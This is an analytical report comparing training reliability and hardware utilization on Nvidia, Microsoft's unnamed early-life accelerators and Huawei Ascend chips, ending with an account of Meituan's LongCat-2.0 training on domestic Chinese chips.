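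Goodput was 77.0%. Reflection counts the 1.7 days of other work as lost time, and excluding them would raise the figure to about 83%. Restarts account for only part of the remaining loss. The median restart took 9.7 minutes, with 5.5 spent detecting the failure, shutting down the job and rescheduling it, and 4.2 starting the training software. If the average was similar, the 103 restarts took about 17 hours, but the job lost more than three days. Most of the rest was presumably repeated work and a few much longer outages.

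Restarts also slowed training in a way that goodput does not measure. After each restart, training took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed, and in 19 cases the job crashed again before reaching that level. This lowered average MFU from 21% to 18%. Multiplying 18% by the 77.0% goodput gives about 14% of the cluster's theoretical peak over the whole period.

For the last fifth of the training steps, Reflection relaunched the job with fixes it had collected earlier in the run, including better detection of hardware faults, new alert thresholds and a different checkpoint frequency. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. The improved period lasted only 3.4 days, so some of the gain may be luck, but its size suggests that much of the earlier loss was avoidable.

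Many of the faults were in software. A bug in Nvidia's communication library prevented network-card failures from registering as errors, so the job hung instead of stopping. The run also crashed once when login credentials expired.

A smaller cluster of recent Nvidia chips had a similar failure rate. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 B200s, or one per 39,000 GPU-hours. With so few failures, the true rate could easily be one per 25,000 or one per 65,000. Automatic retries came about 11 minutes apart, but only four of 12 series of retries got training running again.

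Some faults appear only at scale. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes training the Swiss model Apertus on up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200s. One of Nvidia's compiler libraries crashed at random during startup. The fault was hard to reproduce in tests, but at full scale it caused almost every launch to fail. Another bug, in the Linux kernel, repeatedly crashed machines during long jobs. Kernel developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel version validated for the supercomputer still contained it.

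A new accelerator from another maker should therefore be judged against new Nvidia systems as well as mature ones.

### Microsoft's early-life accelerators

The most detailed account of immature hardware is *SIGMA*, which Microsoft Research published in December 2025. It covers a cluster of 1,688 to 2,144 accelerators between March and early August of that year. The paper does not name the accelerator or its maker, so its results can't be attributed to any particular chip, Chinese or otherwise.

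The 5.52 disruptions a day in the cluster's early months amount to one per 7,000 accelerator-hours, about four times the rate for Beam.

The disruptions were also harder to diagnose than on a mature platform. Many had no defined error code and showed up as vague system errors or as jobs that silently stopped. New types of failure kept appearing as the hardware and software changed, and alerts designed for mature platforms often missed them. Engineers had to compare logs and measurements by hand while the rest of the cluster sat idle.

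Other faults didn't stop training but made it wrong. In four months, Microsoft found errors in four basic parts of the software:

- The attention code computed wrong gradients when it used the vendor's library.
- Matrix multiplications that should have given equal results gave different ones.
- A routine that multiplies the matrices of several experts at once returned errors on some accelerators when the experts were spread over several chips.
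- A normalization layer inside attention accumulated small errors in its gradients.

Microsoft began testing for such errors before each training run. It runs a component with the same inputs and weights on the new hardware and on an established platform, then compares the outputs, gradients and updated parameters after ten training steps. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and Microsoft investigated any score below 0.99. The attention module's outputs scored 0.9998, but its updated parameters scored only 0.16, so checking the outputs alone would have missed the fault. Some mismatches were harmless, such as those in two components that differed only because the platforms generate random numbers differently.

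Testing the hardware first also makes it easier to find mistakes in the model. The worst problem in Microsoft's list wasted 15 days of training and took 14 days to diagnose. Its cause was a poor choice of starting weights, which could have ruined training on any chip.

### Testing, restarting and repairing automatically

Microsoft reduced the time lost to disruptions in three ways.

Many jobs failed in their first 20 minutes, often while still loading data or a checkpoint, which suggested that some machines were already faulty when the jobs began. Microsoft therefore ran either a quick or a comprehensive set of tests on each machine before giving it a job, and the scheduler used only machines that passed.

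The longest time any large job ran before failing rose from 24 hours in March to 80 hours in July, although it fell back to 26 hours in May. Microsoft says the average also improved substantially but publishes only these maximums. At the original rate of roughly one failure every four hours, an 80-hour run would have been extremely unlikely, so reliability clearly improved, though the maximums don't show by how much.

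**Detecting faults and restarting jobs.** The system collects measurements from the accelerators, network and operating system, and engineers can change what it collects by editing a settings file. When a job slows down relative to its own history, the system compares the job's machines with one another. In synchronous training, healthy machines do nearly the same work at the same time, so one that behaves differently is suspect.

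Written rules identify known faults. For unknown ones, a language model proposes a cause, writes code to test it against the measurements, and repeats this until one machine stands out. The system then isolates that machine and restarts the job on healthy ones. If performance returns to normal, the diagnosis was probably right. Another program then writes a rule for the new fault, checks it against past data, and adds it to the existing ones, so the system can recognize the fault immediately next time.

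Average recovery time fell from 2.5 hours to about ten minutes. Most of that reduction came in April, when the first automated rules brought the average down to 22 minutes. The share of hardware failures that needed no human help rose from 43% to 98%.

**Repairing machines.** The system may reboot a machine that has a software fault, but for a hardware fault it files a repair ticket with the diagnosis attached. Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, accepts the diagnosis without repeating it, withdraws the physical machine and moves the virtual machine to a healthy host. The replacement must pass the same tests before it rejoins the cluster.

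Before this, two teams had passed each case between them by hand. The time to detect a bad machine and validate its replacement fell from 56 hours to five. Those figures apply only when a replacement is available immediately. A developer with few spare chips would have to wait for the repair.

### What 94% utilization measures

Microsoft's headline result is an "effective utilization" of 94.45% for July alone. This is the share of all accelerator-hours in which a job was using the hardware. It differs from goodput because it counts an accelerator as fully used even when it is repeating work lost in a crash.

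The paper also describes the result as a 7.9-fold improvement, because the figure for March was 12%. Most of that gain came from heavier use of the cluster rather than better reliability. In March, 86% of accelerator-hours were already available, but jobs had reserved only 13%. Availability then rose to about 98%, while use rose to nearly full capacity.

The main training run's reported total of one stability incident in 75 days counts problems with the model's learning, not machine failures. No large job had run for more than 80 hours without a failure by the end of July, so the run must have stopped at least 22 times.

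The run still produced a capable model, SIGMA-MoE, which Microsoft trained on 2,048 accelerators. It has 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active, and its test scores were broadly comparable with those of DeepSeek V2, a slightly larger Chinese model from 2024. Early-life hardware can therefore complete a substantial pre-training run, at least with several months of work by a team that can change both the training software and the way the cluster is managed.

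MFU rose from about 10% to 21.08% over 12 weeks. Doubling the batch from 16 to 32 million tokens raised it from 10.3% to 13.0%. Dividing the layers more evenly among the pipeline stages and speeding up the code that routes tokens to experts raised it from 13.8% to 18.8%. Microsoft also found two causes of stragglers. Files left in a machine's memory by earlier jobs interrupted training, and Python paused at different times on different machines to clear unused memory. Fixing both raised average speed from 85% to 98% of the best speed the run had reached.

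Neither of these problems is specific to new accelerators. Reflection also had to coordinate Python's memory clearing on its Nvidia cluster, and leftover files caused memory failures during Apertus's training. Beam's MFU at full speed was also 21%. But MFU is measured against each chip's own peak, so chips with equal MFU can run at different speeds.

### How the worst machines leave the pool

Failure rates tend to fall as operators learn which faults recur and which machines have them. The fall was unusually large at the phone maker vivo, whose AI lab trained its models on a cluster of several thousand GPUs. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (vivo AI Lab, 2025) reports that the lab cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% and reached an effective training time of 99%. The report does not name the GPUs' maker.

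The lab doesn't say what the percentages refer to, but they are probably the share of machines that fail each day. If so, and if each machine had eight GPUs, a job on 2,048 GPUs would at first have failed about five times a day, and later once every four days.

Part of the improvement came from fixing recurrent problems such as memory errors. The lab also found that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so it kept them out of large runs. This makes those runs more reliable but doesn't improve the average machine. Faults were similarly concentrated at Lablup, where three of its 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine from a job.

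Excluding machines requires having spares. Reflection used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, choosing the best-performing machines and leaving the rest for less important work. Microsoft's users held back about 3% of their cluster. Setting machines aside is harder for a developer that can't buy enough accelerators, because it has trouble replacing the lost computing capacity.

### Huawei's figures for recovery

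Comparable figures for Huawei's Ascend chips would have to include the number of failures, the number of chips and the running time, but Huawei's published claims are mostly about recovery. *FlashRecovery* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a Huawei system that restored training on a cluster of 4,800 "devices" in 150 seconds, and reports that recovery takes almost the same time at different scales.

If that also holds for much larger clusters, cutting restarts from ten minutes to 150 seconds on the hypothetical 50,000-chip cluster with early-life reliability would raise the ceiling on the share of time spent training from at most 24% to 61–70%, before subtracting time for saves and repeated work. But a recovery time measured in an experiment doesn't show how often a production cluster fails, or how long recovery takes when the cause is unclear.

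In Huawei's Ascend manuals, *Parameter Description* lists software recovery options that restart the whole job, only the affected pod (a group of containers), or only the failed process. *Recovery Time (MindSpore)* covers the choice of checkpoint interval. Both are instructions for operators and contain no results from real clusters.

Huawei claims 40 days of sustained training on its cloud platform but, like the other sources here, doesn't give a failure rate per chip. Without that rate, we can't tell whether Ascend clusters resemble Microsoft's early-life cluster, a new Nvidia cluster or a mature one.

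### The records in common units

The table shows each record as chip-hours per failure, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, divided by the number of failures. A higher number is better. The table omits vivo because the unit of its failure rate is uncertain.

| Record | Chips | What counts as a failure | Chip-hours per failure | Recovery time | Goodput or nearest measure |
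|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | up to 16,384 H100 | Unexpected interruption | 50,000 | about 5 min (Epoch AI's estimate) | over 90% |
| Meta, larger research cluster | 16,000 A100 | Job failure linked to hardware | 30,000 | 5–20 min, plus queueing | – |
| Meta, smaller research cluster | 8,000 A100 | Job failure linked to hardware | 82,000 | 5–20 min, plus queueing | – |
| ByteDance, 70-billion model | 9,600 Hopper | Resolved incident, without deliberate restarts | 134,000 | under 2 min for most faults, once located | up to 97% |
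| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 Hopper | Resolved incident, without deliberate restarts | 74,000 | under 2 min for most faults, once located | up to 97% |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300 | Restart of the job | 29,000 | 9.7 min (median) | 77.0%; 92.3% after fixes |
| Lablup | 504 B200 | Recorded failure event | 39,000 | 11 min between retries | – |
| Microsoft, early months | over 1,600, unnamed | System disruption | 7,000 | 2.5 hours; later about 10 min | – |
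| FlashRecovery | 4,800 "devices" | – | – | 2.5 min | – |

The rows are only roughly comparable, mainly because operators counted different things. Meta's figure for its research clusters excludes crashes that set off no alarm, while Llama 3's total includes software faults. Microsoft counted disruptions anywhere in the cluster, including any that did not stop a large job, so its figure may look worse than it would under Reflection's definition.

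ByteDance's recovery times exclude the time taken to detect the fault, but Reflection's and Microsoft's include it. ByteDance's goodput is the highest value its cumulative figure reached, whereas Beam's 77.0% covers the whole run, including time when the cluster was doing something else.

Failure rates per chip-hour also don't account for each chip's speed. A GB300 has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, so a developer needs fewer of them to train the same model. Beam's failure rate was about 70% higher than Llama 3's per chip, but lower per unit of peak computing. Adjusting for speed raises the failure rate of slower chips relative to the H100's, because more of them are needed. Matching an H100 cluster's peak speed takes about 30% more Ascend 910Cs.

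## Measured training speed on non-Nvidia chips

A cluster with 30% more Ascend 910Cs can match an H100 cluster's peak speed, but it will train about as fast only if it reaches a similar share of that peak. Huawei and several other Chinese organisations have measured this share, called model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), on Ascend chips. Some also changed one part of the training system at a time and timed the result, which is more informative than a single MFU figure.

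### Keeping the pipeline busy

Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 8,192 Ascend chips and reports an MFU of over 52% in *Pangu Ultra* (2025). The model is dense, meaning every token uses every parameter. Each chip had 64 GB of memory, as the Ascend 910B does.

Huawei split the cluster into 128 data-parallel groups and ran the model in each group as a pipeline of eight stages. At the start of a step only the first stage has work, because the others are waiting for its results. At the end the stages run out of work one after another. To shorten the wait, each group divides its share of the batch into micro-batches and passes each one on as soon as it is ready. With p stages and n micro-batches, the idle share of the step is

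$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+n}$$

At the full batch size of 2,048 passages, each group received 16. Treating each passage as one micro-batch gives 7/23, or about 30.4%, in line with Huawei's figure of 30.45%. Adding chips makes the problem worse if the batch size stays fixed, because each group then gets fewer micro-batches.

Huawei reduced the idle time by interleaving the stages. Each stage held six slices of about two layers, taken from different depths of the model, instead of one block of about 12 consecutive layers. Each micro-batch went through the eight stages six times, and the last stage could start work after seven slices instead of seven full blocks. The idle share fell to 7/(7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8%. In theory this shortens a step by a quarter, but it requires more messages, because each micro-batch moves between stages 47 times in each direction instead of seven.

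Huawei was already using the interleaved schedule when it measured 43%, so interleaving does not explain the later rise above 50%. Most of the later changes fused kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, so that the chip reads and writes its memory less often. One fused kernel splits a matrix multiplication and the exchange of its results into small pieces, and the chips send the first pieces while they compute the rest. The total improvement was nine percentage points, not 9% as Huawei describes it, and training became about 21% faster.

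### Why mixture-of-experts models score lower

A month later Huawei reported an MFU of 30.0% in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). That model has 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, and Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

A mixture-of-experts model needs much less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size, but the cluster still has to store and update all the parameters. The fixed costs of a step are therefore set against less useful work. There are new costs as well:

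- In every layer, the chips send tokens to their experts and collect the results.
- Some experts receive more tokens than others, and the chips that hold the popular ones keep the rest waiting.
- The host processors, the ordinary CPUs that issue instructions to the accelerators, need to know how many tokens each expert will get before they can schedule the next exchange. The accelerator can sit idle in the meantime.
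- Memory runs short, so the chips throw away intermediate results during the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. MFU does not count this recomputation as useful.

Huawei made training 16% faster by keeping more of the intermediate results or moving them temporarily to the host's memory. It gained another 11% from overlapping communication with computation, 16% from reducing host delays, and 6% from fusing kernels. Together these changes raised MFU by 58.7% over the baseline. Huawei also predicted which experts would be busy and moved them between chips, which it says improved MFU by a relative 10%.

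The cluster's total speed rose from 0.61 to 1.46 million tokens per second, partly because Huawei enlarged it from about 4,000 chips to 6,000. Speed per chip rose by a factor of 1.6.

A developer can also avoid imbalance by capping the number of tokens per expert and letting the surplus skip the layer. Huawei tried a cap of 1.5 times the average load. Its 718-billion-parameter model dropped about 8% of the tokens, and smaller test models learned less well with the cap, so the company kept every token and accepted the lower speed. Two developers with the same MFU may differ in whether they drop tokens.

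*HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of training software from Huawei and Zhejiang University on the Ascend 910C. A dense model of about 7 billion parameters reached 48.0% MFU on 128 dies, while a 505-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model reached 19.1% on 768 dies. The larger model's chips spent 65.1% of each step computing, 31.4% waiting for communication and 3.5% idle. Sending tokens to and from experts took 19.5% of the step.

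Even if the chips had never waited, the MFU would have been only about 29%, partly because the system recomputed 47 of the model's 51 layers. The two tests also differed in scale, so not all of the gap between them comes from the experts.

Low scores for these models are not peculiar to Huawei's hardware: Beam and Microsoft's SIGMA-MoE both reached 21%.

### Xing 4, one change at a time

China Telecom's report on its Xing 4 models, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), gives a rare series of separate measurements. The company pre-trained a 285-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model (about 17 billion active) on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. It tested the changes below on 1,024 "NPUs", Huawei's term for its accelerators, which could mean packages or dies. Every test used 16 passages of 262,144 tokens per step.

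| Change | Step time before | Step time after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaving the pipeline | 36.4 s | 34.2 s | 6.0% |
| Replacing the original pipeline with sharding | 36.4 s | 31.8 s | 12.6% |
| Reorganising the optimizer | 31.8 s | 28.9 s | 9.1% |
| Choosing what to recompute | 28.9 s | 26.9 s | 6.9% |
| Computing the attention index's gradients earlier | 28.9 s | 24.5 s | 15.2% |

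With sharding, each chip stores a slice of every layer. The chips assemble each full layer just before they use it and discard it afterwards, so every chip works on every layer and there is no pipeline to fill. For a pipeline with four stages and eight micro-batches, the formula above implies that chips are idle 27% of the time. Step time fell by less than half that percentage, presumably because assembling the layers also takes time.

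Sharding requires fast links, so China Telecom kept the frequent exchanges inside each superpod and sent only combined gradients between superpods. It used the Huawei software that Sun and colleagues describe, and their tests show why the standard tools suit this hardware poorly. PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, packs many parameters into one large message. This helps on ordinary networks, but on 16 dies in a superpod, the packing and unpacking took 0.45 seconds per step. Huawei's software sends each parameter matrix separately. In a comparison of the two complete systems, a step took 3.72 seconds with PyTorch and 2.61 seconds with Huawei's software.

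The next gain came from the optimizer, the part of the program that turns gradients into parameter changes. Xing 4 uses one called Muon, which has to process each parameter matrix as a whole. When a matrix was spread over several chips, each chip rebuilt it, did the same calculation and kept only its own slice of the answer. China Telecom instead assigned each matrix to a single chip, which does the calculation once and sends the other chips their slices.

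The company then tested two changes separately, both starting from 28.9 seconds. One was to choose which results to keep in memory by comparing how long each takes to recompute with how much space it occupies. In a single layer, for example, one attention kernel took 38 milliseconds and produced 193 MiB of output, while another kernel took 16 milliseconds and produced 656 MiB, so keeping the first output saves far more time per MiB.

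The other change concerned sparse attention, in which a small network called an indexer selects which earlier tokens each token attends to. The indexer has its own training signal, and computing its gradients immediately after each layer, instead of during the main backward pass, let the chips discard its intermediate results sooner.

China Telecom did not report a run with both changes. If their effects were independent, a step would take about 22.8 seconds with both. But both changes affect memory use, so the gains may overlap. The fastest measured configuration took 24.5 seconds per step, which made training 49% faster than with the original pipeline.

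### A cost that grows with the cluster

Host processors also run logging, monitoring and other background services, which can delay the training program. China Telecom reserved separate processor cores for different parts of that program and moved background work elsewhere. Training speed rose by 1–2% on 512 accelerators and by 5–10% on 8,192.

This is probably because a machine interrupted by a background task falls behind the others, and a larger cluster is more likely to have such a machine in any given step. The true overhead may exceed 5–10%, since the fix probably did not remove all of it.

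Tests on a few hundred chips therefore overstate the speed of a full-size run. China Telecom measured none of the table's step-time improvements at 8,192 accelerators, and some may be larger or smaller at that scale.

### Fitting the model to the chip

The 910C is fast at multiplying matrices but comparatively weak at other arithmetic and at moving data to and from memory. Besides multiplying matrices, every layer of a model has to normalize numbers, choose experts and rearrange tokens, and the matrix units may be idle during these steps.

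China Telecom compared a 60-layer design with experts 1,536 wide to a 45-layer design with experts 2,048 wide, keeping the total size of the experts the same. The 45-layer model also used eight experts per token instead of six. It trained about 10% faster because each layer had more work for the matrix units and there were fewer layers to add other overhead.

Huawei came to a similar view when it simulated about 10,000 designs for Pangu Ultra MoE. A 61-layer design trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66 layers. Having fewer layers to compute would explain about half of that gain. Huawei also chose matrix dimensions that are multiples of 256 so that, after the system splits the matrices among several chips, each piece still divides evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks the chip multiplies.

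A developer can make such choices when designing a model for Ascend, but not when continuing to train somebody else's model, because its architecture is already fixed.

### Tripling a low baseline

*SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026) describes how the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute post-trained the DeepSeek-V4 family on 910Cs for operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. With an open-source training recipe, the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached an MFU of 11.67%. The institute raised this to 34.22%, or 2.93 times the baseline.

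Communication had taken 52% of the chips' running time. Combining partial results and gradients took 25% of running time, and passing results along the pipeline took 19%. Sending tokens to experts took only 7.6%, which the institute attributes to the superpod's fast links. The institute responded by splitting each attention layer across two chips instead of four.

The computation also had obvious waste. The backward pass of DeepSeek's sparse attention took 17% of computing time, more than any other kernel, yet the chip's vector units were calculating for less than a tenth of the time it ran. The kernel spent much of the rest moving data. In one step the system launched 40,063 separate conversions between number formats, which took 6% of computing time.

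Engineers fused many of these small operations, cutting the time for one activation function from 1.48 seconds per step to 0.17. For the most complicated kernels, the institute built AuraKernel, an AI agent that repeatedly rewrites code and tests it on the chip. The agent made the backward pass of sparse attention 21–24% faster and one normalization kernel almost 12 times as fast. Weaker software has been a large part of Huawei's disadvantage, and agents like this could reduce the number of specialists needed to improve that software.

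This post-training used fixed texts rather than reinforcement learning, so the MFU is also relevant to pre-training speed. The MFU does not show that the system can sustain that speed for months.

The institute tested stability in a separate experiment, training the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 800 steps on 128 NPUs without an invalid or skipped step. The 34.22% figure is for V4-Pro and does not apply to that cluster.

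The institute improved utilization by a factor of 2.93, compared with 1.21 for Pangu Ultra, mainly because the open-source recipe it started from used the hardware so poorly. Pangu Ultra started at 43%, above the level at which the institute finished. A developer without a strong engineering team might get something close to the open-source recipe's original utilization.

### What MFU hides

MFU on the same chip can vary widely with model size. *TurboGR* (2026), which covers training recommendation models on the Ascend 910B, reports values from 0.43% for a tiny model to 39.34% for a larger one. Small models do not require enough arithmetic to keep the chip busy.

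Developers also disagree on a chip's peak. Sun and colleagues calculate MFU using a peak of about 353 TFLOP/s per 910C die, while Blablová and Rahman list 752 TFLOP/s for the two-die package, or 376 per die. With the higher peak, the 505-billion-parameter model's MFU would be 17.9% instead of 19.1%. Peak figures for Nvidia's chips vary too. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) uses a 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s for the B300, a tenth below the figure in Blablová and Rahman's comparison.

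The numerator also varies, mainly because of attention. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on using AI to develop training software, puts attention's core calculation at 18.8% of all operations in one small model and 26.5% in another. *ForgeTrain* used the same counting method for the H100 and Ascend, but could not confirm that Huawei's own training library, MindSpeed, counts operations the same way. Totals also depend on which pairs of tokens are included. Sun and colleagues count only the pairs in which a token attends to an earlier one, and counting every pair nearly doubles the attention total.

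Xing 4 took 24.5 seconds per step, which the short formula converts to about 17 TFLOP/s per NPU, less than 5% of even a single die's peak. But the formula ignores nearly all the work of attention and its indexer, which took 64% of the computing time in the layer that China Telecom profiled. Because the test passages were 262,144 tokens long, the result cannot be compared with an MFU measured on short passages.

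Huawei's two figures for Pangu Ultra MoE are also hard to reconcile. An MFU of 30.0% on a 910B with a peak of 376 TFLOP/s implies 113 TFLOP/s per chip, but the reported 1.46 million tokens per second implies only about 57. Attention and an extra layer that the model uses to predict further tokens must account for some of the difference. Huawei may also have calculated MFU from a lower peak, since the 910B comes in several versions.

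Many published speeds come from very short tests. Sun and colleagues averaged their largest model's speed over 21 steps, or less than three minutes of training. The Olmo-core researchers reported the highest rate they observed for each configuration and sent tokens to experts at random, which avoids the shifting imbalances between experts in real training. Both are reasonable ways to test software, but a production run will usually be slower.

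### Delivered speed per chip

Multiplying MFU by peak speed gives the useful computation each chip does per second, which matters more to a developer than MFU itself. The table gives this figure for the Ascend runs and for three runs on Nvidia hardware. One of the Nvidia runs, from *Mecellem Models* (2026), trained small Turkish language models on H100s. The table counts a 910C, which has two dies, as one chip.

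| Run | Chips | Model | MFU | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Delivered (TFLOP/s per chip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 8,192 Ascend, probably 910B | Dense, 135 billion | 52% | 376 | 196 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascend 910B | Experts, 39 billion active | 30% | 376 | 113 (57 from token count) |
| Huawei and Zhejiang test | 64 Ascend 910C | Dense, 7 billion | 48% | 706 | 339 |
| Huawei and Zhejiang test | 384 Ascend 910C | Experts, 505 billion in total | 19% | 706 | 135 |
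| SLAI T-Rex | Ascend 910C | Experts, 1.6 trillion in total | 34% | 706–752 | 242–257 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100 | Dense, 405 billion | 41% | 989 | 405 |
| Mecellem | up to 400 H100 | Dense, 1.7 and 4 billion | 19–21% | 989 | 185–205 |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300 | Experts, 23.4 billion active | 21% | 2,250–2,500 | 470–525 |

The figures for SLAI T-Rex and Beam hold only if their developers divided by the 16-bit peak. If either used an 8-bit peak, its delivered speed would be about twice as high.

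When training large dense models, an H100 delivered about twice the computing throughput of a 910B. The 910C came within 20% of the H100, but that test used 64 chips and a much smaller model. H100 throughput can also be low. On the Mecellem models, an H100 delivered no more than a 910B did on Pangu Ultra.

For mixture-of-experts models, one GB300 trained about as fast as two to four 910Cs, and its peak speed is 3.0 to 3.5 times that of a 910C. Well-tuned Ascend systems therefore seem to use about the same share of their peak speed as Nvidia systems do, at least for a few minutes at a time. On this evidence, Huawei's main disadvantage is the speed of the chip itself.

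I would not put much weight on the exact ratio, because the models, context lengths and counting methods all differ. A fair comparison would train the same model on each chip with equally good software. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) came fairly close in *HAPMoE*, running the same mixture-of-experts models, with the same numerical precision and measurement method, on Nvidia H800s, AMD MI300Xs and Ascend 910Bs. But they were testing software that decides how to divide a model, and show the results for each chip only in a chart. Each single-vendor cluster also had 16 accelerators, too few to show the delays that appear with thousands.

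Nvidia's software is still improving too. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) reports that replacing only the code that handles the experts made training 41% faster on 512 GB300s. Most of the expert arithmetic ran in an 8-bit format, which the 910C does not support natively. If Beam had gained as much, one GB300 would have matched roughly three to five and a half 910Cs.

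## Developers' accounts of complete runs on Chinese chips

Most measured speeds on Ascend chips come from tests that lasted minutes. The evidence that Chinese chips can train a large model for weeks comes mainly from developers' accounts of their own runs.

The largest of these runs produced Meituan's LongCat-2.0, released on June 30, 2026. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model so far to complete full training on Chinese-made chips.

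### What Meituan has said

Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for an average token. Pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens with "no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes". Meituan's launch post, quoted by Nugraha (2026) in *LongCat 2.0*, gives the number of chips as "over 50K AI ASICs". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work.

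Meituan has not published a technical paper on LongCat-2.0, and its English and Chinese statements about the model differ. Nugraha found that the English post does not name a chipmaker or use the words "China" or "domestic". Wu (2026), in *行业观察｜揭秘美团“龙猫”*, a report for the business magazine Caijing, quotes Meituan's Chinese statement that it did all the training on domestic chips, from the first token to the last. Wu adds that the model did not start from weights trained on GPUs. If that is right, LongCat-2.0 meets the definition of full-process training.

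"No rollbacks" presumably means that Meituan never had to return to a much earlier checkpoint because the model itself had gone wrong. The run must still have had failures. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job on 50,000 chips would fail about 800 times in 33 days, and Meituan built a system that replaces faulty chips and servers within minutes.

Meituan had trained on Chinese chips before this run. According to Wu, it decided to use domestic chips in July 2023 and completed its first end-to-end run around the Chinese New Year of 2024. Later that year it trained a 450-billion-parameter model on 16,000 chips but never released it. LongCat-Flash, with 560 billion parameters, followed in September 2025. Meituan did not reveal at the time that it had used Chinese chips, and the model's card, Meituan's *LongCat Flash Chat*, mentions only "tens of thousands accelerators".

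Engineers from the chipmaker had been working at Meituan's offices since the second half of 2023. For LongCat-2.0, the two companies dealt with 33 communication bugs and 57 problems with operators, the basic calculations that make up a training step.

### Fitting the model into small memories

Wu gives the chip's memory as 64 GB, compared with 80 GB for Nvidia's H800, and the bandwidth of its links as 392 GB per second. (The article lists 900 GB per second for the H800, but that is the H100's figure. Nvidia cut the H800's links to 400 to comply with export rules.)

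Memory was therefore the tighter constraint, and LongCat-2.0's lookup table for short sequences of tokens, which holds 135 billion of the model's parameters, made it worse. Looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, but at two bytes per parameter the table occupies 270 GB, more than the combined memory of four of these chips. Meituan split the table across chips and counts this as a sixth kind of parallelism, alongside data, pipeline, tensor, expert and context parallelism. Context parallelism divides one long text among several chips, and Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's Chinese post, reports that Meituan extended it to more than 512 parts.

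Meituan saved memory in several other ways. It divided one copy of the optimizer's working data among the data-parallel groups, which normally each keep a full copy. It discarded some intermediate results and recomputed them later, and moved data off a chip automatically when memory ran out. It also sent padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length, to "zero-computation experts", which return their input unchanged. Easy tokens can use the same experts, so the number of active parameters varies between 33 and 56 billion.

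Meituan grouped the machines into superpods of up to 48. According to i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips*, an Ethernet-based network connects the superpods. Meituan says it raised pre-training throughput by about 30% by keeping the most frequent exchanges inside superpods. However, the English post puts the gain from all its optimizations together at just "over 35%" compared with a naive implementation. Either the other optimizations added only about 4%, or the two figures have different baselines.

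### Getting the same answer twice

Computers round the result of each addition, so the total of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. Accelerators usually add partial results as they become ready, so the same training step can give slightly different gradients each time. These differences rarely harm learning, but they make hardware faults harder to spot.

Meituan wrote deterministic operators, which always add numbers in the same order so that repeated runs give identical results to the last bit. They are slower because some calculations can't start until others finish. Machine Heart's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* reports that deterministic operators on Chinese chips were at first 20 to 70 times slower than ordinary ones, and that Meituan reduced the performance loss to about 5%.

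Those figures probably describe different operators. In the Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the 5% loss applies to the operator that computes attention's gradients. The new deterministic version runs at 0.95 times the speed of the ordinary one and 1.6 times the speed of the old deterministic one, so the ordinary version was only about 1.7 times as fast as the old deterministic one. A slowdown of 20 to 70 times fits better with the operators that add scattered numbers into a table, which became tens of times faster when Meituan rewrote them, according to Machine Heart. The English article is unreliable on other details too, since it puts the cluster at 5–6 million cards, probably a mistranslation of 50,000–60,000.

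Meituan also changed how the chips add up long lists of numbers. The chips add the numbers in pairs, then add the pairs' totals in the same way, and so on, so each number in a list of 1,024 goes through ten additions. Rounding errors have more chances to build up in a simple running total, where the first number goes through 1,023 additions.

Meituan's system checks for silent data corruption by repeating selected calculations on the same chip and comparing the results bit by bit. If the operator is deterministic, any difference indicates a fault. This should catch intermittent errors, but it could miss a permanent defect that produces the same wrong result both times. Meituan has not said how many faults the check found.

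### Where the 70% and 1.5-times claims come from

Two widely repeated figures, a 70% lower daily failure rate and an MFU 1.5 times as high, come from Meituan's launch announcement, which Yang (2026) reproduces in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*. Meituan attributes the lower failure rate to automatic recovery, to adding and removing chips during the run, and to better handling of errors in HCCL, Huawei's communication library. It attributes the higher MFU to better scheduling, memory use and control of operators.

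Later accounts confused which organization had reported which results. Cunningham attributes both claims to Huawei. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* (xyzlabs) credits Meituan but adds an MFU of over 30% and a 14% gain in operator efficiency. *三年蛰伏、匿名冲榜杀进全球前三，美团龙猫2.0能否改写“万亿级”参数模型国产算力新叙事？* (Zhao, 2026) shows that those two figures come from the Shenzhen institute's post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

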